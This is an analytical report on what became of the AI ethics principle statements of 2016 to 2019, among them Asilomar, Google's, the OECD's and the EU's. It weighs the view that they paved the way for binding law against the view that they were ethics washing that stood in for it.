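# What became of the AI principle statements of 2016 to 2019

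## What the statements said, and how to tell what became of them

An AI principle statement is a public document in which an organisation lists general values or commitments for artificial intelligence, with no legal penalty for breaking them. Between 2016 and 2019, companies, governments, professional bodies, universities and campaign groups issued well over a hundred of these, along with several hundred similar strategies, codes and recommendations. Some fit on a page, while the one from IEEE, the engineers' professional association, runs to almost 300 pages.

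People who study these documents disagree about what they accomplished. Some think the documents prepared the way for binding law. Others think they substituted for law while companies preferred to have none. Still others think they mostly failed, because the wording was vague and nobody was accountable for following them. Deciding between these views requires tracing individual promises into later company policy, technical standards and law. That requires knowing what the promises were and having a consistent way to judge how far each one progressed.

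### Who wrote them, and why then

Jessica Fjeld, a Harvard researcher who later catalogued the statements, told the Berkman Klein Center (2020) that in early 2018 she felt she was hearing about "a new set of AI principles every other day". Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 documents, 88% of which dated from after 2016. Private companies wrote 19 and government agencies wrote 18. Most of the rest came from universities, intergovernmental bodies, charities and professional societies, and a few came from less usual issuers, including one political party and one federation of unions. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for more than a third of the documents. None came from an individual African or South American country.

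The statements appeared when they did partly because things had begun to go wrong in public. appliedAI, a German initiative that mapped the debate at the end of 2018, listed the episodes leading up to it. Google's photo app had labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015. A self-steering Tesla in Florida had failed to tell a white truck from the sky in 2016, and its driver died. Cambridge Analytica had used some 50 million Facebook users' records to target voters, and in March 2018 the UN accused Facebook of spreading hate speech that fed violence in Myanmar. The list shows what people were worried about, but it is weaker evidence of why any particular organisation wrote a statement.

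For Google the cause is easier to identify. The company had built AI to analyse drone footage for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme. Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that thousands of employees signed a petition against the work in April 2018 and that dozens resigned the following month. Google published its principles in June.

Governments had a more routine reason. They were writing national AI strategies, which came to include a passage on ethics as a normal part, though the effort varied a good deal. According to appliedAI, Denmark gave ethics a few lines in January 2018, while Italy made it the first challenge in its strategy that March.

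### The main statements

In September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI to do research and recommend good practice. Fortune (2016) quoted the partnership's announcement that it did "not intend to lobby government". Its *Tenets* list eight commitments that members endeavour to uphold. Most concern openness and dialogue, but one includes a clause on opposing AI that would violate international conventions or human rights.

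The Asilomar AI Principles came out of a conference in California in January 2017. CSER (2017), a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, called the conference a sequel to a 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, hosted both. Its staff condensed existing proposals into a list and surveyed the attendees before they arrived. At the conference, small groups revised the candidate principles, and the organisers then polled everyone on each version. They kept those that at least 90% supported, according to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), which left 23. The institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists five on research, thirteen on ethics and values, and five on longer-term matters such as superintelligence, and has 5,720 signatures.

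OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, published its Charter in April 2018. The Charter is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI promised to spread the benefits broadly and to avoid helping anyone concentrate power unduly. In an unusual provision, the stop-and-assist clause, it also promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The clause would typically apply when the project had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

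Two months later Google announced seven principles, including social benefit, avoiding unfair bias, safety testing and accountability to people. It also listed four kinds of application it would not pursue: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that breaches internationally accepted norms, and anything whose purpose violates international law and human rights. The company called the principles "concrete standards" and said in the same post that it would continue to work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

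The Montreal Declaration was developed more slowly and with more public involvement. Université de Montréal began the process in November 2017 and held some 15 workshops with more than 500 citizens, experts and others. It unveiled the declaration on 4 December 2018 (Mila, *Official Launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). *The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* has ten principles with about sixty sub-clauses, some of them very specific, such as a right to disconnect from digital services in private life.

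The first edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, published in March 2019, sets out eight general principles, from human rights to the competence of operators. A large network of volunteers wrote it to inform technical standards, and IEEE was already developing a series of these, the P7000 projects. IEEE published the edition without chapters on autonomous weapons and AGI safety, which missed the deadline.

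An expert group appointed by the European Commission presented its guidelines on 8 April 2019, after a consultation on the draft drew more than 500 comments. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) defines a trustworthy system as one that is lawful, ethical and robust, and that meets seven requirements: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, non-discrimination, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. The group also supplied a checklist for developers to assess themselves, and issued the final version of it in July 2020 after a pilot with outside organisations.

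The last two statements came within days of each other. According to the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, its 36 members adopted its AI principles on 22 May 2019, along with six other countries, including Argentina and Brazil. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles for everyone involved with AI and five recommendations for governments. It is not legally binding, but the OECD treats it as a political commitment and expects adherents to do their best to follow it. The G20 drew its own AI principles from the text that June, and the OECD revised the recommendation in 2023 and 2024.

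On 25 May the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence led the release of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, a set of fifteen principles covering research, use and governance. Leading universities and an industry league that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent endorsed them, according to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019). The principles are closer to Asilomar's than to the OECD's, because the drafters wanted to avoid a "malicious AI race" and encouraged research on the risks of superintelligence.

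### Counting the principles

By 2019 there were enough of these documents for researchers to study them in bulk. Jobin and her co-authors at ETH Zurich did a scoping review, a systematic search for how much material exists on a subject and what it covers. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, they included a document only if it was in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, came from an institution, referred to AI or a related notion in its title or description, and expressed a moral preference for some course of action. They then coded the texts by hand and arrived at eleven themes.

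Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. The other themes appeared in fewer, down to 13 for dignity and 6 for solidarity. The set contains no documents from China, and the language rule may be one reason.

These are counts of mentions, and each heading covers several different ideas. The Zurich team grouped non-bias, plurality, accessibility, remedy and redress under justice and fairness, so a company that offered to check its data for bias and a union that wanted a right of appeal would each count once toward the same total.

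In *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, Fjeld, Achten and colleagues (2020) compared 36 prominent documents and sorted 47 principles into eight themes: privacy, accountability, safety and security, transparency and explainability, fairness and non-discrimination, human control over the technology, the promotion of human values, and professional responsibility. When it introduced the project, Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic (2019) reported that many documents touched on every theme and all touched on at least a few, while just under half referred to human rights. Human control and professional responsibility have no separate headings in the Zurich list. The categories therefore depend partly on who drew them up, although both teams found transparency, fairness, privacy, safety and accountability among the central themes.

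The largest count, described in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, covers more than principles. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University looked for soft law, meaning programmes that create substantial expectations about conduct without direct enforcement by government. They found 634 about AI from 2001 to 2019, about 90% of them from 2017 to 2019. The public sector created 36% of the programmes. *Soft law 2.0*, an article on the same database, lists 158 of the 634 as sets of principles, 344 as recommendations or strategies, 60 as standards and 12 as voluntary moratoria or bans.

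About 30% of the programmes publicly mentioned some means of implementation or enforcement. Of the figures in the three studies, this is the most useful for working out what happened next. The researchers counted staff training, internal committees, budgets and executives' expressions of support as well as verification by outsiders, so a firm that ran a training course counts the same as one that let in an independent auditor. The figure also covers only what issuers wrote down at the start, and some organisations may have had internal measures that they never publicised.

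The database also shows that 82% of the statements were meant to influence outsiders as well as the issuer. The exceptions include Google's principles and Deutsche Telekom's, which the researchers classed as rules for the company's own staff. Google can keep or break its principles itself, but the OECD's depend on what several dozen governments, and the companies under them, decide to do.

Issuers also differed by region. In Europe, governments, alone or in alliances, produced around 81% of the programmes, and private companies acting alone produced hardly any. In the United States, companies acting alone produced 23%, about the same share as government.

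### Same word, different promise

Jobin and colleagues found that the documents converged on five themes, but much of their paper explains why they agreed less than they seemed to. On transparency, the most common theme, documents differed about what anyone should disclose: source code, the use of data, a system's limitations, who is responsible for it, or investments in AI. Audits were proposed mainly by data protection offices and nonprofits, while the private sector mostly suggested technical solutions.

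The main statements differ just as much from one another. The Asilomar participants agreed on two narrow kinds of transparency. It should be possible to find out why a system caused harm, and a system that takes part in a judicial decision should give an explanation that a competent human authority can audit. Within weeks, Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, objected that this was "much too narrow" for systems whose actions most people would be unable to perceive. IEEE's volunteers went further than Asilomar and wanted the basis of any particular decision always to be discoverable. In the OECD's current text, developers owe people an account of the factors behind an output only "where feasible and useful". The Montreal drafters wanted public authorities to have access to the code itself, including private companies' code,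 so a developer could fully meet the OECD's version without meeting Montreal's at all.

Even when a principle had 90% support, the people who signed it could read it differently. One Asilomar principle warns against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, and the Future of Life Institute published comments on it from two signatories. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with the principle but said it "bothers me" because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was close, and so distracted from job losses and terrorism. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville took it as a reason to assume that AI will become maximally capable and to prepare for that. The two would probably have struggled to agree on a policy based on it.

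The statements also differed on weapons. The Asilomar participants opposed an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. Google ruled out weapons and other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people, but kept its other military work. The Montreal Declaration required that a human being make any decision to kill, which leaves room for a great deal of AI in a weapon before that decision. It would be fair to summarise each as "opposes AI weapons", but that summary omits almost everything needed to check whether anyone kept the promise.

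### Values, procedures and prohibitions

This report traces each commitment separately, because one document usually contains several kinds. Some commitments state a value, such as that AI should be fair or benefit everyone. Some call for a procedure, such as testing a system, documenting it or reporting its failures. Others are prohibitions, like Google's on weapons.

Values, procedures and prohibitions differ in what a later observer can look for. To check a value, somebody first has to decide what counts as meeting it, and Google itself noted that telling fair from unfair bias "is not always simple". A procedure leaves records, or their absence is noticeable. One contract can be enough to show that a prohibition was breached if the wording is precise, but the wording was often loose. Google's surveillance pledge, for example, depended on "internationally accepted norms", and reasonable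 people disagree about what those are.

The Montreal Declaration has all three kinds, sometimes under one heading. Its principle of prudence begins with a general duty of caution, which is a value. It then calls for tests before a system goes on the market, open to the relevant public authorities, and for sharing discovered flaws publicly, both of which are procedures. A prohibition on handing the decision to kill to a machine comes later, under responsibility. OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause is harder to classify because it forbids competing and requires helping, but only after a trigger. It fits best as an incomplete procedure, since the company left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements".

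### A yardstick

All three kinds of commitment can be judged on the same scale, by the furthest point each has reached and where it reached that point.

| Stage | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Repeated only | Others quote or endorse the commitment, and nobody acquires a new duty |
| Written into company procedure | A company has turned it into an internal process or test that someone can check |
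| Written into a technical standard | A standards body has set out in detail how to meet it |
| Written into binding law | A statute or regulation requires it, and a named body may penalise a breach |
| Enforced | That body has penalised someone |

The California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), a resolution that a member of the state Assembly introduced in June 2023, is a clear example of repetition. It would express the Legislature's support for the principles as guiding values but require nothing of anyone. IEEE's well-being principle got further. By 2020 it had its own standard, a method for assessing how an AI system affects people's well-being. *IEEE 7010* (2020) comes from people who had worked on both the standard and the well-being chapter of *Ethically Aligned Design*. The European expert group's checklist falls in between. It is specific enough to use, but it counts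 as company procedure only where a company has adopted it.

A commitment need not pass through the stages in order. Legislators can impose a duty that no standards body has addressed, and a company can adopt a procedure and later abandon it. The same commitment may be law in the European Union and an aspiration in Texas. A technical standard ranks above company procedure because outsiders can check conduct against the same text, though following it is usually voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

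The scale also cannot prove that a statement influenced a law. If a statute requires what a 2018 statement recommended, the commitment has reached law, but legislators may have taken it from data protection, product safety or anti-discrimination law, all of which are older than the Asilomar conference. Showing influence takes further evidence, such as a drafting history or distinctive wording that appears in both texts.

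An author can also retreat from a commitment in three ways. The author may delete the text, as Google did in 2025 with its list of applications it would not pursue, or replace it with weaker wording. The author may also leave the text in place but act against it. This is the hardest to establish, because it requires showing both what the author did and that the text covered it. Some cases are hard to classify. Euronews (2026), reporting on the principles OpenAI issued in April 2026, said the company would no longer step aside for a safety-conscious rival, but the 2018 Charter, with its stop-and-assist clause, was still on OpenAI's website in June.

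The eighteenth Asilomar principle reads, "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." It names nobody who must obey it and gives no test for when ordinary military competition becomes an arms race. No company could carry it out alone, and Google's weapons pledge was a different commitment, about Google's own products. IEEE's committee on autonomous weapons had not finished its chapter when *Ethically Aligned Design* was published. On 28 September 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that ministers and UN officials at a forum in New York had called on states to begin negotiating a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. They wanted the talks to start that November, at the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty on especially harmful arms. There was therefore no treaty yet, and more than nine years after Asilomar the principle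 stood at "repeated only" on the scale. The institute still publishes the principle, and it co-sponsored the New York forum.

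## The view that principles prepared the way for law

People who think that principles come first and law follows would not be surprised by nine years without a treaty on autonomous weapons. The UN adopted the non-binding Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. The two covenants that turned its rights into treaty obligations entered into force only in 1976, as Risse, Ropp and Sikkink note in *The Power of Human Rights*. In their 2023 paper on international AI governance, *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen cited the declaration as an example of soft law that lets states try out commitments before formalising them. They would have preferred a treaty on AI but thought governance could not wait for one.

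### The argument step by step

Gary Marchant, the Arizona State law professor who helped build the database of 634 soft-law programmes, made this argument about AI early and at length. *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Marchant, 2019) starts from what he called the pacing problem, which is that AI develops too fast for any traditional regulatory system to keep up. In the United States, an agency often needs more than a year just to turn a proposed rule into a final one, according to the 2020 Brookings report *Soft law as a complement to AI regulation*.

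AI was also hard to regulate because it is used across industries overseen by different agencies. Marchant pointed out that no existing regulator was responsible for some of the risks people worried about, such as biased algorithms, mass unemployment and superintelligence. He also thought governments would hold back because they were competing with one another and did not want to slow their own industries. Barring a disaster, he expected no comprehensive regulation for some time.

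Soft law can fill the gap because almost anyone can write it. A professional society can publish a code without a legislative majority and revise it when the technology changes. Several groups can try different versions at once. A voluntary code can also apply in many countries, whereas a statute normally applies only in the country that passed it. Despite these advantages, Marchant called soft law a second-best solution that was "often the only game in town, at least initially", and he accepted that responsible companies would comply while others ignored it.

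*Lessons learned from AI ethics principles for future actions* (Hickok, 2020) described principles as groundwork for later governance and as a guide to what policymakers should prioritize. A legislator who starts drafting after a few years of such statements has a list of problems, names for them, and some idea of who objects to what. But the vocabulary was less settled than it looked, and Hickok complained that this made it harder to hold authors to account. Sometimes even the terms differed. Wallach and colleagues observed that the Beijing principles have "harmony" where other statements have human rights. A legislature that borrows the headings therefore still has to decide what they require.

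The last step of the argument, in which legislators borrow from the principles, was still a forecast when Marchant was writing. A committee of the UK House of Lords recommended a cross-sector AI code in April 2018 and added, in a passage Marchant quoted, "In time, the AI code could provide the basis for statutory regulation". Marchant described soft law as sometimes a "transitionary phase of governance" that gradually hardens into regulation. He thought this might already have begun, citing a California resolution of September 2018 that expressed support for the Asilomar principles. Since the resolution imposed no duties, it counts only as a repetition of the principles.

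Brookings offered an example from outside AI. After engineers developed the Wi-Fi 6 standard, the US communications regulator opened a large band of radio spectrum in April 2020 so that people could make full use of the standard. In this case, a voluntary standard shaped a legal decision. But the decision gave companies something they wanted, whereas most AI principles would impose duties on companies if they became law.

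### Why states choose soft law, and when it hardens

The theory behind the argument comes from the study of treaties. Kenneth Abbott, a law professor, and Duncan Snidal, a political scientist, helped develop the standard account of what makes international law hard or soft. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) defines legalization by three characteristics. Obligation means a rule legally binds the parties. Precision means the rule states unambiguously what conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation means the parties have given a third party, such as a court, authority to interpret and apply the rule and settle disputes. Law is hard when all three are high and becomes softer as any of them weakens.

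How binding a rule is, how precise it is, and how much authority it gives to others can vary separately. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise but gives almost no authority to anyone else. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, is vague, yet Abbott and colleagues ranked its type of rule as virtually equal to the hardest law, because the courts have authority to decide what it means. Most AI principle statements of 2016 to 2019 were low on all three. To move toward hard law, they would need to become binding and to gain either more precise wording or a body with authority to decide what the wording means.

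Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, reviewed the reasons that Abbott, Snidal and others had given for states choosing soft law over hard law. Soft agreements are easier to negotiate and intrude less on sovereignty. They leave room to learn when the facts are uncertain, and states may promise more when they need not fear enforcement. Hard law makes a promise more credible because the consequences of breaking it are worse, so states tend to want it when cooperation would bring large benefits and cheating would do serious damage.

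Abbott and Snidal (2004), in *Pathways to international cooperation*, explained that states occasionally go straight to a strong agreement but more often reach one through "way stations" such as non-binding declarations. They take the indirect route because they are unsure about the problem, their partners and the political reaction at home. Each state commits only as far as it finds comfortable and goes further as its doubts are resolved.

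The agreements on the ozone layer followed this pattern. In 1985, states signed a convention that was binding but mostly general. Two years later they added the Montreal Protocol, which set precise and elaborate rules, and they later adopted a procedure for dealing with non-compliance. The ozone agreements are an encouraging precedent for AI principles but not a very close one, since the parties were legally bound from the start.

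This theory is also in tension with the pacing problem. On Abbott and Snidal's account, law should harden as uncertainty falls. But if AI keeps changing quickly, much of the uncertainty will remain. That speed explains why principles came first, and it also gives legislators a reason to keep waiting. Anyone who holds the view has to explain why legislators would stop waiting. Perhaps enough of the problem stays the same for them to learn from experience with voluntary rules, as Marchant hoped, or perhaps a scandal forces them to act.

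Abbott and Snidal wrote that states sometimes design soft law as a way station to hard law, but that "often it is preferable on its own terms". Shaffer and Pollack were more sceptical. They expected soft and hard law to build on each other when powerful states agree, but thought that powerful states that disagree, as the United States and the EU did over genetically modified food, may each promote new rules to undermine the other's. By this reasoning, AI principles should become binding sooner within a single jurisdiction than through a treaty that the United States, the EU and China must all accept.

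### How a norm spreads

Abbott and Snidal mostly ask what states stand to gain. A companion theory, set out by Finnemore and Sikkink in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), deals with how people come to regard some conduct as proper. It defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and describes a three-stage life cycle.

In this theory, a norm emerges when committed people, called norm entrepreneurs, persuade some governments to adopt it, usually working through an organisation. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker appalled by the battle of Solferino in 1859, did this for the protection of the wounded and helped found what became the Red Cross. If enough states adopt the norm, it reaches a tipping point and cascades, as other governments follow because they want legitimacy, want to fit in or care what their peers think. In the last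 stage people stop arguing about the norm, partly because professional training teaches each new generation to take it for granted.

Women's suffrage took a long time to reach the tipping point. Twenty countries had adopted it by 1930, more than eighty years after the campaign's first convention at Seneca Falls, and about 48 more followed in the next twenty years. The ban on landmines moved faster. About 60 states supported it in May 1997, and 124 had joined the treaty by the end of that year. In both cases the tipping point came at around a third of the world's states, and Finnemore and Sikkink thought it rarely came earlier. They added that some states matter more than others. Britain and France produced landmines, so their support counted for more than that of a country that neither made nor used them.

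The Future of Life Institute and IEEE's volunteers fit the description of norm entrepreneurs fairly well, and the OECD provided a platform. The 42 governments that adopted the OECD principles in May 2019 made up a little over a fifth of the world's states. This is less impressive progress towards a third of states than it appears, because endorsing a general text on trustworthy AI is not a definite act like granting women the vote. A fairer count would include only states that had changed what they do.

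Finnemore and Sikkink also reviewed research on which norms succeed. Clear and specific norms seem to do better than vague ones, and it helps to write a norm into particular international rules, because this settles what counts as a violation. The AI statements were weak on both points. Their subject matter was more promising, because norms against bodily harm to vulnerable people and norms of equal legal opportunity have spread especially well across cultures. This should favour the AI principles on discrimination and weapons over others, such as those on explaining how a model works. But the principle against an arms race in autonomous weapons has not benefited much so far.

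The cycle is "not an inevitable process", and many norms never reach the tipping point. The temperance movement shared many of its organisers with the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage, but failed to win over enough countries.

### Enforcement without a statute

Some people found all this too slow, but Marchant and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez argued that soft law can be enforced before any legislature acts. This requires someone who controls something people need to make compliance a condition of getting it.

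Stem-cell research is the favourite example of people who hold this view. Scientists who want to publish in a leading journal have to show that their work followed agreed standards. Marchant called this a powerful incentive in practice in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (Carnegie Council, 2021). He concluded that the soft-law programmes that worked had credible indirect enforcement and that people saw them as legitimate.

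Others could apply the same kind of pressure to AI. Funders could attach conditions to grants, and insurers could refuse to cover a company without a proper risk-management programme, as some had done with nanotechnology. Buyers could insist on certification. Lavi Ben Dor and Cary Coglianese, writing in Technology and Society's 2021 special issue on AI soft law, treated government procurement as a form of AI governance.

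Existing law could also give voluntary promises legal consequences without a new statute. Marchant suggested that the US Federal Trade Commission, which can act against deceptive business practices, could pursue a company that publicly adopted a code and then broke it. A court could also treat failure to follow a well-known IEEE standard as evidence of negligence. However, the threat of a deception case might discourage companies from adopting a code at all.

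The stem-cell case may not transfer easily to AI. Journals have power over academics because careers depend on publication, but a company can sell an AI product without publishing anything. Marchant conceded that guidelines work best when following them is in a company's interest, and that following AI guidelines may mean giving up profitable conduct, such as manipulating users.

Another incentive on his list is a problem for this view, because companies may follow soft law to avoid formal regulation. *Soft law 2.0* gives the example of video-game publishers, who set up their own rating system to prevent government interference. If that is why companies comply, a successful code removes much of the reason for passing a law.

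The Charles Koch Foundation, which favours limited government, funded the project behind the special issue, as Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael (2021) disclosed in its editorial. Brookings reported support from Microsoft, Google and IBM. This funding is a reason to check the hopeful claims against what later happened, but it does not make the arguments wrong, and much of the criticism of soft law above comes from Marchant himself.

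### What should have happened if the view is right

If this view is right, later laws should contain concepts from the statements, either in distinctive wording or with a drafting record that traces them to a statement. The view would be much less convincing if, for example, the drafters of the EU AI Act had worked entirely from older product-safety law.

If principles prepared the way for law, places with strong statements should also have legislated sooner than similar places without them. Timing alone would not prove this, because a government that already wanted to regulate AI would probably have produced both the principles and the law. Stronger evidence would be that work on the principles saved legislators time or won over people who would otherwise have blocked a bill.

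Commitments should also have become more precise. "Avoid unfair bias" ought to have become something like a duty to test a hiring system on named groups and keep the results. A general duty would also support the view if a court or regulator had authority to interpret it, since a law can be vague and still be enforced, as the Sherman Act has been. A 2026 document that was as general as its 2018 predecessor, and that nobody had authority to interpret, would be evidence against the view.

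### Most soft law never hardens

The best objection comes from the supporters' own material. Marchant recalled discussions about 15 years earlier in which people insisted that only hard law could govern nanotechnology, and in 2021 the United States still had no law specific to it. He meant this as a warning about slow legislatures, but it is equally an example of 15 years of soft law not leading to a statute. Most AI programmes lacked even a public mechanism for carrying out their promises. In international law, Abbott and colleagues found that whaling rules had stayed about as hard as before and exchange-rate rules had become softer. They declined to take a position on whether law generally hardens over time. The Universal Declaration and the ozone convention are well known partly because they succeeded, so they are weak evidence of how often declarations lead to law.

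Supporters have replied in different ways. Technology Liberation Front's *AI Governance on the Ground vs on the Books* (2022) describes such flexible arrangements as a complement to formal law and "sometimes even a substitute" for it. That may be a reasonable position, but it gives up the claim that principles prepare the way for law. Marchant's reply keeps more of the claim. He thought principles could come to be enforced without a legislature, if courts held companies liable for ignoring established practice or insurers refused to cover companies that ignored it. Researchers can at least check this by looking for such court cases and insurance policies.

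He mainly defended soft law, however, by comparing it with the alternatives. He adapted Churchill's remark about democracy, suggesting that soft law may be "the worst form of governance, except for all the others". On this view, if no statute was available in 2018, a weak code was better than nothing, and a principle that never became law did little harm. Floridi, a philosopher who has written widely on AI ethics, disputes this, arguing that rules without institutions to enforce them can leave people worse off than no rules, because the appearance of protection reduces the political pressure for real regulation.

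## The view that principles stood in for law

Floridi worried about how weak rules affect the demand for strong ones, whatever the people who wrote them wanted. Other critics went further and accused companies of talking about ethics to keep regulation away. They called this ethics washing, by analogy with greenwashing. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2019), who was then helping to write the EU's ethics guidelines, defined it in *AI at the service of society* as encouraging debates about ethics to delay, avoid or replace regulation.

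### Ethics as the easy option

Ben Wagner made the argument in *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (2018), before the EU and the OECD had published their principles. Almost everyone in technology policy agreed that something must be done, but few could say what. Wagner thought ethics appealed to politicians who could not or would not regulate, because it looked like a policy and needed no legislation. It also gave a respectable purpose to the self-regulation that companies already practised.

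Wagner's example was a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team stressed how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind was then in a scandal over 1.6 million people's health data, which had been shared without a legal basis, and the team member blamed the British government. The talk of ethics drew attention away from a breach of existing law.

Wagner was also puzzled that the European Commission wanted to base non-binding ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights instead of simply calling for people to apply the charter to AI. He called the result "potential fundamental rights", because nobody could go to court over them. The Commission threatened stricter regulation but did not say what would trigger it. People were therefore most likely to gain enforceable rights if companies violated the guidelines often and in public.

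Wagner proposed six minimum criteria for taking an ethics framework seriously. The organisation behind it should involve outsiders early, submit to independent oversight, explain its decisions, and justify its choice of values. The framework should not replace human rights, and it should make clear what happens when its commitments conflict with the law. Many of the statements would fail the oversight criterion, since most AI soft-law programmes did not publicly mention any means of enforcement.

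### Who paid for the field

Rodrigo Ochigame's article in The Intercept, *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019), is mainly about money, a subject Wagner's essay barely covers. Ochigame had spent 14 months as a graduate researcher in the AI ethics group of Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab. Ito financed many projects through a $27 million fund based at the lab and at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which later published the catalogue of principles by Fjeld and her colleagues. The fund's first director had led Google's public policy work on AI. Most of the money came from two technology investors, Pierre Omidyar, who also funds The Intercept, and Reid Hoffman, a Microsoft board member.

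Ochigame argued that companies used this academic work to steer debate towards voluntary principles and laws that required technical adjustments without much effect on profits, and away from laws that restricted or banned a technology. In 2019, for example, San Francisco and three other cities banned facial recognition, while Microsoft lobbied, notably in Washington state, for milder laws that would require tests for bias. Large companies might even prefer a mild law to none, because they can afford compliance teams more easily than small competitors can.

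The article's most detailed evidence concerns the Partnership on AI, which had said it did not intend to lobby. In November 2018 its staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement on a California bill that would end cash bail and expand the use of algorithms to decide whom to jail before trial. Ochigame and several colleagues opposed these algorithms altogether because they rely on records of arrests and convictions, which are poor measures of how a person will behave. The Partnership's statement instead listed minimum requirements for using them responsibly. Ito complained privately to a hedge-fund billionaire that the Partnership's members "water down stuff we try to say". The final version did add that many experts thought nobody should be detained on a score alone, without an individual hearing.

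Ochigame was a party to this dispute and had volunteered for one of the groups campaigning against jail expansion. Ochigame acknowledged that none of the major companies in the Partnership sold pretrial risk tools, so the case is weaker evidence of commercial motive than it first appears. It is better evidence of a habit of treating a political question, whether to use a system at all, as a technical question about how to improve it.

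It is easier to show that technology firms funded research than to show what influence the money had. Metzinger warned university leaders that the firms were paying for research to create an illusion of action, Times Higher Education reported. But some recipients became severe critics of the industry. Microsoft, Google and DeepMind helped fund the AI Now Institute in New York, which has since called for much tougher regulation than those companies would like.

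### Who was at Asilomar

A nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, organised the Asilomar principles, but Blue and Hogan (2024) argue in *Getting democracy wrong* that the process still favoured industry. The institute chose the agenda and the guests, many of whom had a financial interest in AI. The public could read the principles afterwards but had no part in writing them. Adopting a principle required 90% agreement, but only among the people the institute had invited.

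Blue and Hogan name some of the people who were missing, including Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and Safiya Noble, who study the harm existing systems do to women and minorities. They also object to the principles' call for healthy exchange between researchers and policymakers, because policymakers should sometimes be in conflict with an industry. The conference borrowed its format from a 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, who organised that meeting, warned in 2008 that such self-governance would come too late once corporate scientists dominated a field.

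They also criticize the process for promoting longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future from catastrophe should be a priority now. They think this drew attention away from present harms and the companies responsible for them. In *What's wrong with AI ethics narratives*, Tafani makes the broader charge that technology companies substitute science fiction for problems of injustice that would be expensive to fix.

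The criticism about participation is the most convincing of these. The Montreal Declaration's public workshops show there was an alternative to an invitation-only meeting. The criticism about the agenda is weaker, because most of the Asilomar principles do not concern the long term. It is also odd to describe the institute as serving industry, since its 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Blue and Hogan object that the letter still left laboratories and experts to write the safety rules, but a pause would have been costly for the companies.

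### The red lines in Brussels

Critics of ethics washing most often cite what happened in the EU's expert group between June 2018 and April 2019. Of its 52 members, 23 came from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, counted 26 industry representatives, including those from trade associations, and only four experts in ethics. The chairman sat on the supervisory board of the software company SAP, which also had an employee in the group and belonged to a trade association with a seat. The group had no academic specialist in data protection.

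The Commission refused to release the members' declarations of independence because they contained personal data, according to *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*. Access Now, a digital-rights organisation in the group, criticised industry's dominance of it and pushed for red lines, although Access Now also received money from technology companies.

The red lines were to be uses of AI that Europe should never allow. The group gave the job of defining them to Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, automated identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that conceal that they are AI.

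Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that industry members then pressed to have the term removed from the whole document. Ursula Pachl of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, said the head of the trade association Digitaleurope had made sure it was removed. The head of Digitaleurope declined to comment. Neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final guidelines.

Several of the uses remained under the heading "critical concerns". *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) lists covert AI, the tracking of individuals and lethal autonomous weapons among the concerns that need careful consideration. Under the guidelines, a system should also not go ahead in its existing form when there is no ethically acceptable trade-off. This is still a kind of prohibition, but the developer decides when it applies, and it is much harder to check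 than a ban on citizen scoring would have been.

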